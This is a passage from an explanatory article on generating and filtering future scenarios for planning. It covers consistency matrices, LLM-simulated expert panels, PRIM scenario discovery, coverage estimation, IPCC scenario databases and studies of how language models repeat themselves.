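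The team also adjusted each failing combination step by step until it became consistent. More than three million ended in the decline group, about half a million in collapse and only about ten thousand in the better world. These counts depend on how the team divided each driver into values, so they aren't probabilities, although Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe the surviving futures as the most probable ones. The team expects errors in its scores to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out, but acknowledges that its members' values inevitably influence their judgement. One wrong score matters less among 1,800 than in the bus company's table, but a bias shared by the whole team would not cancel out. The team plans to publish the matrix so that others can enter their own scores.

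Skipping the consistency check also has risks. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* argues that the usual way of writing storylines doesn't check consistency adequately, which may artificially narrow the range of futures researchers consider.

### A language model as the expert panel

Three drivers with three values each need up to 54 scores to describe how they influence one another, and fifteen such drivers need 1,890. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a language model to produce these scores for a study of Germany's energy transition. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulated all five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The prompts told the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they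 had to settle on one answer for each item. They chose 15 drivers with three values each, which allow more than 14 million combinations, then scored every influence and rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

Software used the matrix to produce 10,000 histories from 2025 to 2050, in five-year steps. It varied the scores at random, more widely where the panel's confidence was low, and added random shocks. The cut from 10,000 histories to one went like this:

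1. A first selection favoured histories that were common or that differed from the others.
2. A plausibility screen removed histories in which progress went into reverse, came in a late rush or jumped without a credible explanation.
3. The language model, now playing ten stakeholders such as industry, unions and consumers, chose four candidates. Its instructions were to prefer histories that reach net-zero emissions by 2050.
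4. The simulated stakeholders scored the four and agreed on one.

In the chosen history, strict climate policy and a higher carbon price arrive only in 2045. This looks a little like the late rush that the screening was meant to remove.

Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so readers can trace any score to the discussion behind it. Few human workshops leave such a full record. They also used random shocks to test whether the results survived small changes to the matrix. Neither check shows that the scores were right, and Ross and Ross did not compare them with a human panel's. Since one model played every expert, the experts' arguments may be less independent than they look. Ross and Ross suggest using different models for different experts and letting people step in at any stage.

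*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) gives some reason for caution, although it covers security surveys rather than energy. When a language model played the same security expert several times, its answers only partly overlapped. Their similarity to human experts' answers was low, and in most cases zero. The paper recommends using simulated experts to explore ideas, not to replace individual experts.

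Ross, one of the two energy researchers, then reused the matrix in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) to produce 500 histories under each of several sets of assumptions. Under most of these sets, almost no histories ended with high emissions. The exception was a set that treated the matrix as uncertain and redrew it in every period with increasing variation, where 2.8 per cent of histories ended with high emissions. Ross explains that the original matrix and the shared starting point pull histories towards the energy transition.

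A filter that kept only the most common outcomes would have removed high emissions altogether, and a climate planner would want to see them. Ross warns that 2.8 per cent is a share of runs, not a real-world probability, and that the method can't reveal drivers missing from the matrix.

### Keeping scenarios that differ

Consistent scenarios can still be nearly identical, as nine of the 11 in the world model were. For written stories, software can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then compares the stories pair by pair and drops one of any two that are too close. Somebody has to decide how close is too close, and the software can still make mistakes. It might drop one of two bus stories that share almost every sentence, even though the council raises the subsidy in one and cuts it in the other, which calls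 for different plans. It might also keep two stories about the same strike because they take place in different parts of the city.

Abdelwahed and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing outcomes instead of texts. Their planner keeps one history for each distinct set of final driver values. One of their case studies covers six countries, which form 15 pairs. Each pair may or may not be at war, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. With a limit of five events, the planner found eight of them. The drawback is that it keeps only one route to each outcome, so an early subsidy cut and a late one would count as the same scenario.

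Clustering, which IBM's software uses, sorts scenarios into groups, and the analyst usually keeps a typical member of each. *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering* (Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel, 2020) groups simulation runs by how they develop over time, because reducing a run to one number can hide something important. For example, the bus company might lose the same total in two runs, steadily in one and all in 2031 in the other, and only the second might bankrupt it. Keeping only the typical members discards unusual scenarios, whatever the groups are based on.

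Another method is to choose the scenarios that lie farthest apart. Suppose the bus company measures distance by counting one point for each step between two values of a driver. Scenarios A and D differ by two steps on each of the three drivers, so their distance is 6, the largest of any pair. A program would pick those two first, then keep adding whichever scenario is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. B is one step from A, and C is one step from D, so a third scenario would add little by this measure. But a company that kept only A and D would probably conclude that everything depends on commuting, and miss that the council's choices could take the same city in opposite directions, as B and C show.

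*Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) used an optimisation program to look for sets of scenarios that were diverse, plausible and comprehensive. The program produced better sets than clustering, scenario matrices or a list of standard scenario types. But the test used one simple simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, and it compared the sets on the same three qualities that the program was designed to optimise.

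A diverse set must also be small enough to use. Carlsen and Talebian found that the global environmental scenario sets they assessed were fairly diverse, but said that covering more futures might mean adding redundant scenarios.

Scenario Diversity Analysis assesses how diverse a set of scenarios is by calculating the distance between them. Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg used it in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* to show that a set of storylines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, was less diverse than it could have been. In *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (2024), Henrik Carlsen of the Stockholm Environment Institute tried using a chatbot to judge diversity and compared it with this method. Carlsen gave ChatGPT-3.5 the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, standard storylines in climate research, and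 asked it to compare them.

| What ChatGPT-3.5 answered | What the analytical method gave |
|---|---|
| Storylines 2 and 4 are similar | The closest pair, at a distance of 2.2 |
| Storyline 3 stands out | Second most distant from the rest, just behind storyline 5 |
| Storylines 1 and 5 are similar | A distance of 3.9, around the middle of the ten pairs |

Carlsen concluded that ChatGPT did relatively well, especially for less than 15 minutes' work. However, its third answer grouped storylines 1 and 5 as both focused on sustainable development, when storyline 5 describes rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. A climate planner who dropped one of them as a near-duplicate would lose an important contrast.

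The version of ChatGPT tested is long out of date, and a current model would probably not make that mistake. The test was also much easier than building a diverse set, because ChatGPT only had to compare five existing texts, not choose five from thousands. Carlsen worried that others could not trace or repeat a chatbot's choices.

Analysts who want statistics instead of stories can keep near-duplicate scenarios but give them less weight. Beath, Smith and colleagues did this with the IPCC's scenario database in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*. Each scenario's weight is its relevance multiplied by its quality, divided by a measure of how closely it resembles the others. Across 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, giving less weight to similar ones moved the median date for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098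 to 2088, but barely changed the median date for carbon dioxide alone. An earlier IPCC report had excluded 13 nearly identical scenarios, all from one modelling group, from its emissions statistics. The number of similar scenarios in such a database partly reflects how many runs each group submitted, which has nothing to do with how likely those futures are.

### Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

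Two scenarios can differ in every driver and still lead to the same choice of plan. Scenario discovery starts with a plan rather than the drivers, and searches many simulation runs for the few conditions under which the plan fails. Decision-makers can use the results to hedge against those conditions, as Benjamin Bryant explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (2009). The method suits organisations that have a model and a plan to test, such as the water managers of the Colorado River basin. RAND researchers developed it in the 2000s, and Bryant and Robert Lempert described it in a well-known 2010 paper.

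Suppose the bus company uses 1,000 runs of its crude model to test its plan to replace all 200 buses. It counts a loss of more than £2.5 million a year as a failure, and the plan fails in 200 runs. The usual program for searching these runs is PRIM (Patient Rule Induction Method), which removes a few runs at a time.

1. PRIM starts with a "box" that contains all 1,000 runs, of which 20 per cent are failures.
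2. It tries cutting a thin slice, such as 5 per cent of the runs, off the top or bottom of each input's range. It makes the cut that most improves the box. Cutting off the 50 runs with the cheapest power, none of which are failures, would raise the failure rate in the box to 21 per cent.
3. It repeats this many times, then checks whether putting any slices back would help.
4. The analyst looks through the resulting sequence of boxes and picks one.

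The company might choose the box in which power for an electric bus costs at least 10 per cent more than diesel and batteries last less than 12 years.

| | Plan fails | Plan succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | 160 | 30 | 190 |
| Outside the box | 40 | 770 | 810 |

The box captures 160 of the 200 failures, or 80 per cent. It contains 190 runs in all, so its density, the share of its runs that are failures, is 160 ÷ 190 = 84 per cent. A larger box would usually capture more failures at a lower density. The company now needs only one story, about expensive power and batteries that wear out too soon, because those conditions cover most of the failures.

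In one of the 40 failures outside the box, power costs 8 per cent more than diesel, batteries last only six years, and the company loses £2.8 million a year with all 200 buses running. The box excludes this case because the power isn't expensive enough. The failures depend on a trade-off between power price and battery life, which would appear as a slanted boundary on a chart, but PRIM can only draw boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

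ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, measured this problem with artificial data in which they already knew the right answer. When the failures formed a tilted rectangle, PRIM's box captured 79 per cent of them at 80 per cent density and missed the corners. When they formed a barbell, PRIM put a box on each end, capturing 68 per cent at 93 per cent density, and left out the bar between them. A planner reading that result would see two separate dangers and not the conditions that connect them. A newer method that can draw slanted lines captured more of the barbell, but its rules were much harder to explain. ter Horst and colleagues concluded that PRIM still seems to be the best choice.

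PRIM can also include conditions that appear only by chance in the sample. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) recommends rejecting any box with a condition that isn't statistically significant.

The results also depend on the company's definition of failure, which counts a run that loses £2.4 million as a success. The search doesn't identify futures in which a plan does unusually well, and a different plan would need a new search. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) selected scenarios that made policies fail and also differed from one another, to avoid choosing several versions of the same failure. They applied the method to infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, adding one criterion at a time to see how each changed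 the selection.

### Ranking by plausibility

Experts can also rank scenarios by plausibility, but they can't read thousands of them. An analyst can instead give a language model one scenario at a time, ask it to score the plausibility from 1 to 5, and keep the scenarios with the highest scores.

The judge was trained on much of the same text as the generator. If it rates scenarios by how well they fit the patterns in that text, it will favor familiar ones over unusual ones. The generator already writes mostly familiar scenarios, so the judge would remove many of the few surprising ones, even though surprises are one of the main reasons for having scenarios.

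*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested a language model as a judge by comparing its ratings of managerial advice with those of 16 human experts. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the experts' average, while the correlation between pairs of experts was only 0.158. This comparison slightly favors the model, because an average is less erratic than one person's scores. But if every pair of experts had that same correlation, one expert's scores would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, still far below the model's 0.715.

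Managerial advice differs from scenarios, so this doesn't show that a judge would reject surprising scenarios. But a judge that closely follows average expert opinion is least useful when the average expert is wrong. The executives in the 1971 survey that Wack reprinted might have given an oil shock a low score, and a model that accurately predicted their average score would have done so too.

Human screeners also reject unfamiliar scenarios. In that example, the workshop votes and CFG's selection removed plausible futures without any help from AI. Carlsen notes that the vast majority of scenarios about sustainable development fit a few broad types, often listed as six, including business as usual, economic optimism and regional competition. A language model should therefore be compared with ordinary experts, not with an ideal reader who welcomes every surprise. The low agreement between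 experts could still be useful, because several people screening separate batches of stories will probably reject different things and let some unusual stories through. A single model that applies the same preferences to every story could remove the same kind of future thousands of times.

The judge's instructions can reduce this problem. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat a scenario as plausible if it can happen. An analyst could apply the same standard by asking the judge to identify any event that could not follow from the ones before it, instead of asking how believable the scenario is. That would remove impossible scenarios while giving strange ones a better chance of being kept.

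The company can also check the stories the judge rejects. Suppose it rejects 3,000 of the bus stories, and 5 per cent of those are worth keeping. If somebody reads 60 of the rejected stories, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one worth keeping is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. Reading them takes two hours at two minutes each.

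## Why a large set can still miss most futures

A filter can only choose among scenarios that a generator has already produced, so if the future that would bankrupt the bus company isn't among its 3,240 stories, no filter will find it. The company therefore needs to know the set's coverage, meaning how much of the range of futures relevant to its decision the set represents. False coverage means overestimating a set's coverage because the set is large.

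### Coverage of what?

Coverage is a fraction, so it needs a denominator. Somebody has to define the possible futures and decide how much each one counts:

coverage = total weight of the futures in the set ÷ total weight of all the futures on the list

The bus company's table of five drivers allowed 162 combinations. If the company has a story for each and gives them equal weight, its coverage is 100 per cent. But the table leaves out driverless taxis, which could be rare, common or dominant by 2040. Adding them as a sixth driver makes 162 × 3 = 486 combinations. Nobody in the existing stories takes a driverless taxi, so the stories cover only the combinations in which such taxis are rare, and coverage falls to 33 per cent.

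The answer also depends on how finely the company divides the futures. Two texts that describe the same events count as one storyline, so retelling a story from the driver's point of view instead of the passenger's doesn't add a new one. If the part of the city also makes no difference to what the company is deciding, its 3,240 stories contain only 36 storylines, one for each combination of 12 triggering events and 3 dates.

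Rios-Sialer (2026) makes a similar argument about language models in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, though mainly out of concern about social bias. A model can use a wide vocabulary and still convey essentially the same meaning every time. Diversity is therefore meaningful only relative to a context, and people have to specify which differences matter to them.

In a simulation or a table, the analyst sets the range of possible scenarios, while a language model's range depends heavily on its training data. Rios-Sialer treats a model as a set of probabilities over every text it could produce, so in principle very few storylines are impossible. But a storyline with a one-in-ten-million chance per request has only about a one-in-2,000 chance of appearing in 5,000 requests. According to Rios-Sialer, some texts become this improbable because the training data leaves out or misrepresents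 some people, and models then overproduce whatever was already most common in the data, a problem known as mode collapse.

In one of Rios-Sialer's experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, wrote love stories about a nurse. By default the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse a man, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. The model could write those stories but rarely did so from the plain prompt. The bus company could likewise start a story with "By 2040 the trams were back", but someone would first have to think of that possibility.

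### Five thousand texts, 412 storylines

Suppose a language model can write 1,000 storylines relevant to the bus company. Twenty of them make up 90 per cent of its output, in equal shares, and the other 980 make up the remaining 10 per cent, also in equal shares. Each common storyline then has a 4.5 per cent chance of appearing in any one text, and each rare one has a 1 in 9,800 chance.

The company asks for 5,000 texts. The chance that a particular rare storyline appears in none of them is (1 − 1/9,800)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 60 per cent. The company can therefore expect to find about 40 per cent of the 980 rare storylines, which is 392. It will almost certainly find all 20 common ones, for a total of 412. On average, the 5,000 texts divide up like this:

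| | Storylines | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Common, about 225 texts each | 20 | 4,500 |
| Rare, found three or more times | 15 | 47 |
| Rare, found twice | 77 | 153 |
| Rare, found once | 300 | 300 |
| Rare, never found | 588 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Doubling the set to 10,000 texts would raise the total only to about 647 storylines, and finding 95 per cent of the rare ones would take about 29,000 texts. This is because the model writes some storylines more often than others. If it wrote all 1,000 equally often, 5,000 texts would include about 993 of them.

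The **effective number of storylines** measures this unevenness. It is the number of equally common storylines that would give the same variety as the actual set, and the formula is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 ÷ (20 × 0.045² + 980 × (1/9,800)²) = 1 ÷ 0.0405 ≈ 25

The sum in the brackets is the chance that two texts picked at random have the same storyline. Here it is about 4 per cent, the same as for 25 equally common storylines. The formula is useful for detecting repetition, but squaring gives the rare storylines almost no weight. If the model wrote none of the 980 rare storylines, the effective number would fall only from 25 to 20.

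In practice, the company wouldn't know that there are 1,000 storylines to find. It could still estimate how much of the model's output consists of storylines it hasn't seen yet by using the **Good-Turing estimate**, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking. The company divides the number of storylines that appear exactly once by the number of texts, which gives 300 ÷ 5,000 = 6 per cent. The company nearly missed the storylines that appear once, so a large number of them suggests that it missed many others.

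The estimate is right, because the 588 missing storylines, at one chance in 9,800 each, make up 6 per cent of the model's output. Yet those storylines are 59 per cent of the total. An analyst who knows only that 94 of the next 100 texts will probably repeat a known storyline might reasonably report 94 per cent coverage. Coverage is 94 per cent if storylines are weighted by how often the model writes them, but 41 per cent if all storylines count equally. The company needs to weight each storyline by how likely it is and how much it would change the choice of plan, which neither figure does.

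Now suppose there are another 1,000 relevant storylines that the model never writes. If all storylines count equally, coverage falls to 412 ÷ 2,000, or about 21 per cent. The 5,000 texts are the same as before, so no calculation based only on them can detect the difference. The Good-Turing estimate is still 6 per cent and the effective number is still 25.

Finding what the set misses requires a list from another source. Barnett and colleagues used one to discover that physical harm was missing from their scenarios. The company could ask a few outsiders to write down 40 storylines before they see any of the model's output. If only 10 of the 40 appear in the 5,000 texts, the model covers about a quarter of the kind of storylines these people think of, or between 14 and 40 per cent after allowing for chance. The outsiders have blind spots too, but these will probably differ from the model's,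 provided they don't ask a similar model to write the list.

All of these figures also depend on sorting the texts correctly by storyline. If software mistakes a reworded story for a new storyline, it will count too many storylines that appear only once, and the estimate of what is missing will be too high. If it lumps rare storylines in with common ones, the estimate will be too low.

### Why a scenario's frequency is not its probability

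Each common storyline in the example accounts for 4.5 per cent of the texts, but that doesn't mean it has a 4.5 per cent chance of happening. A different prompt would change the percentage without changing the city's future. In the company's set of 3,240 stories, each triggering event starts exactly one story in twelve because the company filled in the template that way.

The share of model runs that produce an outcome can sometimes be used as its probability. Weather forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. They can then check whether it rained on about 30 per cent of the days for which 30 per cent of the runs had rain, and correct the forecasts if it didn't. Nobody can check scenarios for 2040 this way, because there aren't hundreds of earlier cases to compare them with.

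### The IPCC's 3,131 scenarios

The IPCC has run into the same problems with a much more carefully assembled set of scenarios. *Mitigation Pathways Compatible with Long-term Goals*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions, draws on a database of scenarios from research teams around the world. Most of the global scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy, land use and emissions together.

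| Stage | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 3,131 |
| Global in scope | 2,266 |
| Passed vetting | 1,686 |
| Passed vetting and had a warming estimate | 1,202 |

*Annex III Scenarios and Modelling Methods* (Guivarch, Kriegler and colleagues, 2022) explains that the vetting mainly compared each scenario's figures for about 2019 or 2020 with real ones. For example, carbon dioxide from energy and industry had to be within 20 per cent of the true figure, and electricity from solar and wind within 50 per cent. The solar and wind test had the most failures, at 377 scenarios. Some rejected scenarios came from an earlier IPCC report and assumed strict climate action starting in 2015. To get a warming estimate, a scenario also had to run to 2100 and include the main greenhouse gases. These checks remove scenarios that get the recent past wrong, but they can't add futures that nobody submitted.

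The IPCC calls the database an "ensemble of opportunity" because nobody designed it as a sample of possible models or futures. Teams submitted the scenarios they had, and those from well-organised research projects were more likely to be included. One project, ENGAGE, supplied 591 of the 1,202 scenarios with warming estimates. Guivarch and colleagues sort those 1,202 into 16 modelling frameworks, three of which account for exactly half. The formula for the effective number, applied to the frameworks' shares, gives about 8, or about 7 if REMIND and its close relative REMIND-MAgPIE count as one. This number measures the variety of models, not of storylines, but all the scenarios from one model depend on much the same equations.

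The frequencies in the database also reflect what researchers chose to study. Of the 1,202 scenarios, 541 (45 per cent) give a better than two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 2°C. Only 29 (2 per cent) are more likely than not to exceed 4°C. Reading these percentages as odds would be far too reassuring, because modellers often start with a temperature target and work backwards to find a way of meeting it. Similarly, a cluster of scenarios uses about 100 exajoules of bioenergy in 2100 because many projects that compare models set that figure as a limit.

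Guivarch and colleagues note that only "optimistic" models, those in which cutting emissions is relatively cheap, reach the lowest temperature targets. The average cost of meeting those targets therefore leaves out the models in which meeting them is hardest.

Most of the scenarios assume middle-of-the-road population growth, and very few explore the extremes. The vast majority of pathways from integrated assessment models also ignore the damage from climate change. This omission is probably the most serious, because adding another thousand scenarios from the same models would not fix it.

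Guivarch and colleagues warn against interpreting the medians as likelihoods. Nappo (2026) goes further in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, arguing that the average scenario and the middle range have no probabilistic meaning. Yet according to Beath and colleagues, the IPCC, campaign groups and national climate committees often rely on such statistics to choose strategies and set targets.

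A committee that adopts the median year for reaching net zero lets the number of scenarios each team submitted influence its target, even if it doesn't believe that year is the most likely. When Beath and colleagues gave similar scenarios less weight, the median year for net-zero greenhouse gases moved by a decade. Even then, the sum of squared shares across modelling frameworks fell by only 8 or 9 per cent, so the effective number of frameworks rose by about a tenth, and reweighting can't add scenarios that are missing from the set.

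The IPCC used to design its scenario set more deliberately. Nappo recounts that it commissioned 40 scenarios for a special report in 2000, partly to cover a wide variety of emission paths. Critics later objected that the IPCC had a conflict of interest if it both created and assessed scenarios, so it switched to voluntary submissions. This gave it more independence and many more scenarios, but less control over what they covered. Nappo lists "missing variety" among the remaining problems. According to the *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* from the IAMC, the consortium of teams that build these models, the next IPCC report will again draw on voluntary submissions, although its authors will decide which ones to use.

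The database can still support conclusions that don't depend on probabilities. Scenarios that meet the same temperature target use very different mixes of energy, and a few such examples are enough to show that there is more than one way to meet it, at least in the models. Nappo also discusses the finding that no scenario in the database met the 1.5°C target with emissions peaking later than 2025. This is decent evidence that a later peak would make the target very hard to reach, because many teams had looked for realistic routes, including ones with delayed action. The evidence would be weaker if all the models ruled out a later peak for the same mistaken reason.

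### When incomplete coverage is enough

A planner could accept all of this and reply that the company doesn't need high coverage. A robust plan only has to perform acceptably, so the company needs only the scenarios that expose the plan's weaknesses. If fifty storylines ruin the plan through expensive power and short-lived batteries, considering one of them is enough. The model's 5,000 texts also cover 41 per cent of the 1,000 storylines, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for four stories from a workshop.

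This argument is good when many storylines expose the same weakness. The table shows the chance that all 5,000 texts miss a weakness, depending on how many of the rare storylines expose it.

| Rare storylines that expose the weakness | Chance that the texts include none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.6% |

So the company will probably find a weakness that shows up in ten different rare storylines but miss a weakness that shows up in only one. If it has a simulation, it can have a program search for inputs that make the plan fail instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance.

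Generating more scenarios won't reveal a plan's weakness if the model can't produce a scenario that exposes it. For example, if driverless taxis would ruin the plan but the model never writes about them, no number of scenarios will show the problem.

Somebody also has to notice the failure. A simulation can calculate the plan's result in every run, but a written story only helps if a person or another program tests the plan against it. Reading 5,000 texts at two minutes each would take 167 hours. If the company read only five, chosen at random, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none contained a rare storyline.

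Finding a weakness also doesn't tell the company how much to spend on fixing it. If a supplier offers to guarantee the price of electricity for £1 million a year, whether the offer is worth taking depends partly on how likely expensive electricity is. The company can't get that likelihood from the number of scenarios in which electricity is expensive.

The four expert stories cover 0.4 per cent of the futures against 41 per cent for the 5,000 texts, but the gap in usefulness can be smaller, because experts can aim their stories at a particular plan or belief, as Wack's team did with the three-miracles scenario. If driverless taxis are the real threat, one expert story about them is more useful to the bus company than 5,000 texts without them, but the experts' small set is no better if they overlook the taxis too. The company could also add the experts' stories to the 5,000 texts, which can't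 lower coverage and will raise it if any of the stories is new.

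## How much language models repeat themselves

The bus company example used an invented language model and assumed that 20 storylines would make up 90 per cent of its output. Researchers have measured how much real models repeat themselves by sending them the same request many times and comparing the answers. Most of these studies used stories, poems, metaphors or research ideas. Very few used scenarios, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a planner would get.

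### Fifty answers to the same question

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on ones people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, and described 25 of the models in detail. They turned each answer into an embedding and measured the similarity between every pair of the 50 answers. Texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score much lower. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

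The standard way to make a model less predictable is to raise its temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely to be chosen. Jiang and colleagues doubled the temperature and added a method meant to keep the text coherent at high temperatures. Even then, 61 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8.

Answers from different companies' models were nearly as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers from 25 models fell into two visible groups. The larger group compared time to a river and the smaller one to a weaver.

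*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that a similarity score means little without a baseline. People who answer the same question also write similar things, and Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how similar. They reported that random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different questions. Part of the gap between 0.2 and 0.8 therefore comes from the difference in topic.

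Two other studies did compare models with people. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) used the same embedding software to compare maths problems written for the same part of a school course. The average similarity was 0.35 for problems from a published curriculum and 0.65 for problems from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The gap was smaller for comments on student essays, at 0.25 for teachers and 0.37 for GPT-5.2. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared the narratives of stories by 10 models with those of stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum. Human judges and three automatic methods all found the models' stories consistently more alike. Models therefore do repeat themselves more than people do, but a score of 0.8 on its own exaggerates how much.

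Si and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), when they had a language model produce 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. This left only about 200 of the 4,000, though a higher cut-off would have left more. By the end, the model had almost stopped producing new ideas.

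### Elias the lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) counted words, which is cruder than comparing embeddings but easier to check. They sent each of five versions of the request "Write a story" to four models 1,000 times, producing 20,000 stories. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of OLMo 3, whose training data is public.

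A lighthouse appeared in 51 per cent of the stories and the name Elias in 27 per cent. At least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "clockmaker" and the names Mara and Elara, appeared in 88 per cent of the stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the stories as in a collection of recent novels.

The request gave the models almost no detail, whereas a prompt about city buses in 2040 would exclude most stories about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts and larger models, but they didn't study it in detail. Stories about lighthouses can also have different plots, so the 51 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the models repeated a storyline.

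Hamilton and Mimno then searched OLMo 3's training data for the source of the pattern. The 11 words were rare in the web pages and books from which the model first learned to predict text. They were more common in the data later used to train it as an assistant, but only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data, about 4 per cent, contained any of them. The share rose from 3 per cent in the first stage of this training to 11 per cent in the last, still far below 88 per cent.

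How often the words appeared in training therefore doesn't explain how often the model wrote them. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but haven't tested, that models learn to avoid the adult content and copyrighted characters that fill many of the training stories, and fall back on harmless ones. If frequency in training doesn't explain which scenarios a model overproduces either, an analyst can't predict them by checking which scenarios are most common in published reports.

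### Does the repetition start before models become assistants?

To build an assistant, a company first trains a base model, which can only continue a text. It then trains the model on examples of requests with good answers, and usually also on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the repetition to those judgements. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, the raters tended to rate the more typical answer (the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability) as more helpful.

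Zhang and colleagues also worked out that, when several answers are equally good, training on ratings with this preference raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The power is 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β is how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a base model writes three equally good bus storylines 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. With a power of 2, the shares become 78, 20 and 2 per cent, so the rarest storyline falls from one text in ten to about one in 46.

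Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that repetition starts before models are trained on preferences. They gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to four open models, using copies saved after each stage of assistant training. For most requests, the average similarity was already above 0.7 after training on example answers, and the later stages raised it only slightly.

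To find out whether the examples had caused this, they trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none dealt with the five topics in the test, which included time and doubt. For four of the five topics, the trained model still used one image clearly more often than any other. Adding one example that used this image raised its share to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the topic. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and 48 per cent of the model's metaphors about time still used a river. The model began to use an odd image only when the training data included five to seven copies of the example.

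Base models could also repeat themselves, even without assistant training. When Fortier and colleagues had the base version of Llama complete a sentence about time, it compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, 87 per cent of the metaphors used a river.

These experiments covered five topics and small models, and metaphors are much shorter than scenarios. But they suggest that the favourites are already in the base model and appear more often when it answers like an assistant. Ratings can then strengthen the pattern. Zhang and colleagues' own measurements fit this account. One model's diversity score for poems, out of a maximum of 100 per cent, fell from 45 per cent in the base model to 21 per cent after training on example answers and 11 per cent after training on preferences.

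### What a million poems show

The best evidence that models can do better comes from *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026). Matthews and Hamilton had 16 open models write 1,130,888 poems, covering every pairing of 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects. They measured the overlap between two poems by dividing the number of distinct content words in both by the number in either.

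Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems. The most common 1 per cent of rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50 per cent of each model's rhymes, compared with 12 per cent in a collection of 1,442 published poems by people.

However, each model also used between about 9,800 and 20,000 different rhyming pairs. Matthews and Hamilton had at first doubted whether the models could rhyme at all, because the same few rhymes keep recurring in a small sample. They concluded that models can produce varied work but mostly don't, and that it takes a very large sample to see the variety.

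This resembles the bus company's invented model, which has a few very common storylines and many rare ones, and it is a good argument for generating thousands of texts. But the poems came from 70,680 different prompts, so some of the variety came from the prompts and would not appear if someone sent one prompt a million times. Rare rhymes also don't necessarily mean rare storylines, and some of the rare words were mistakes, such as "unrelentless". Matthews and Hamilton advise users who want variety to ask for unusual content rather than leave the request open.

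*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) also suggests that models can give more answers than a sample shows. It used models' answers to open-ended questions, including one about dream jobs, to estimate how many others each model could have given. For most models, the sample contained about 23 per cent of the estimated total.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on tasks with many valid answers, such as naming people who fit a description or proving a theorem. It found that no model ever gave many of the valid answers, and that repeated requests produced fewer and fewer new ones. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, cites a similar result for essays, in which the variety added by each extra text fell faster for models than for people. Generating more scenarios will therefore probably produce some new ones, but each will take more and more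 attempts.

### Prompts that increase variety

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is **verbalized sampling**, which means asking the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. A typical prompt asks for five short stories with their probabilities, and can add that each probability should be below 10 per cent. The idea is that the most typical single story is a cliché, but a typical list of stories with probabilities includes a range of stories.

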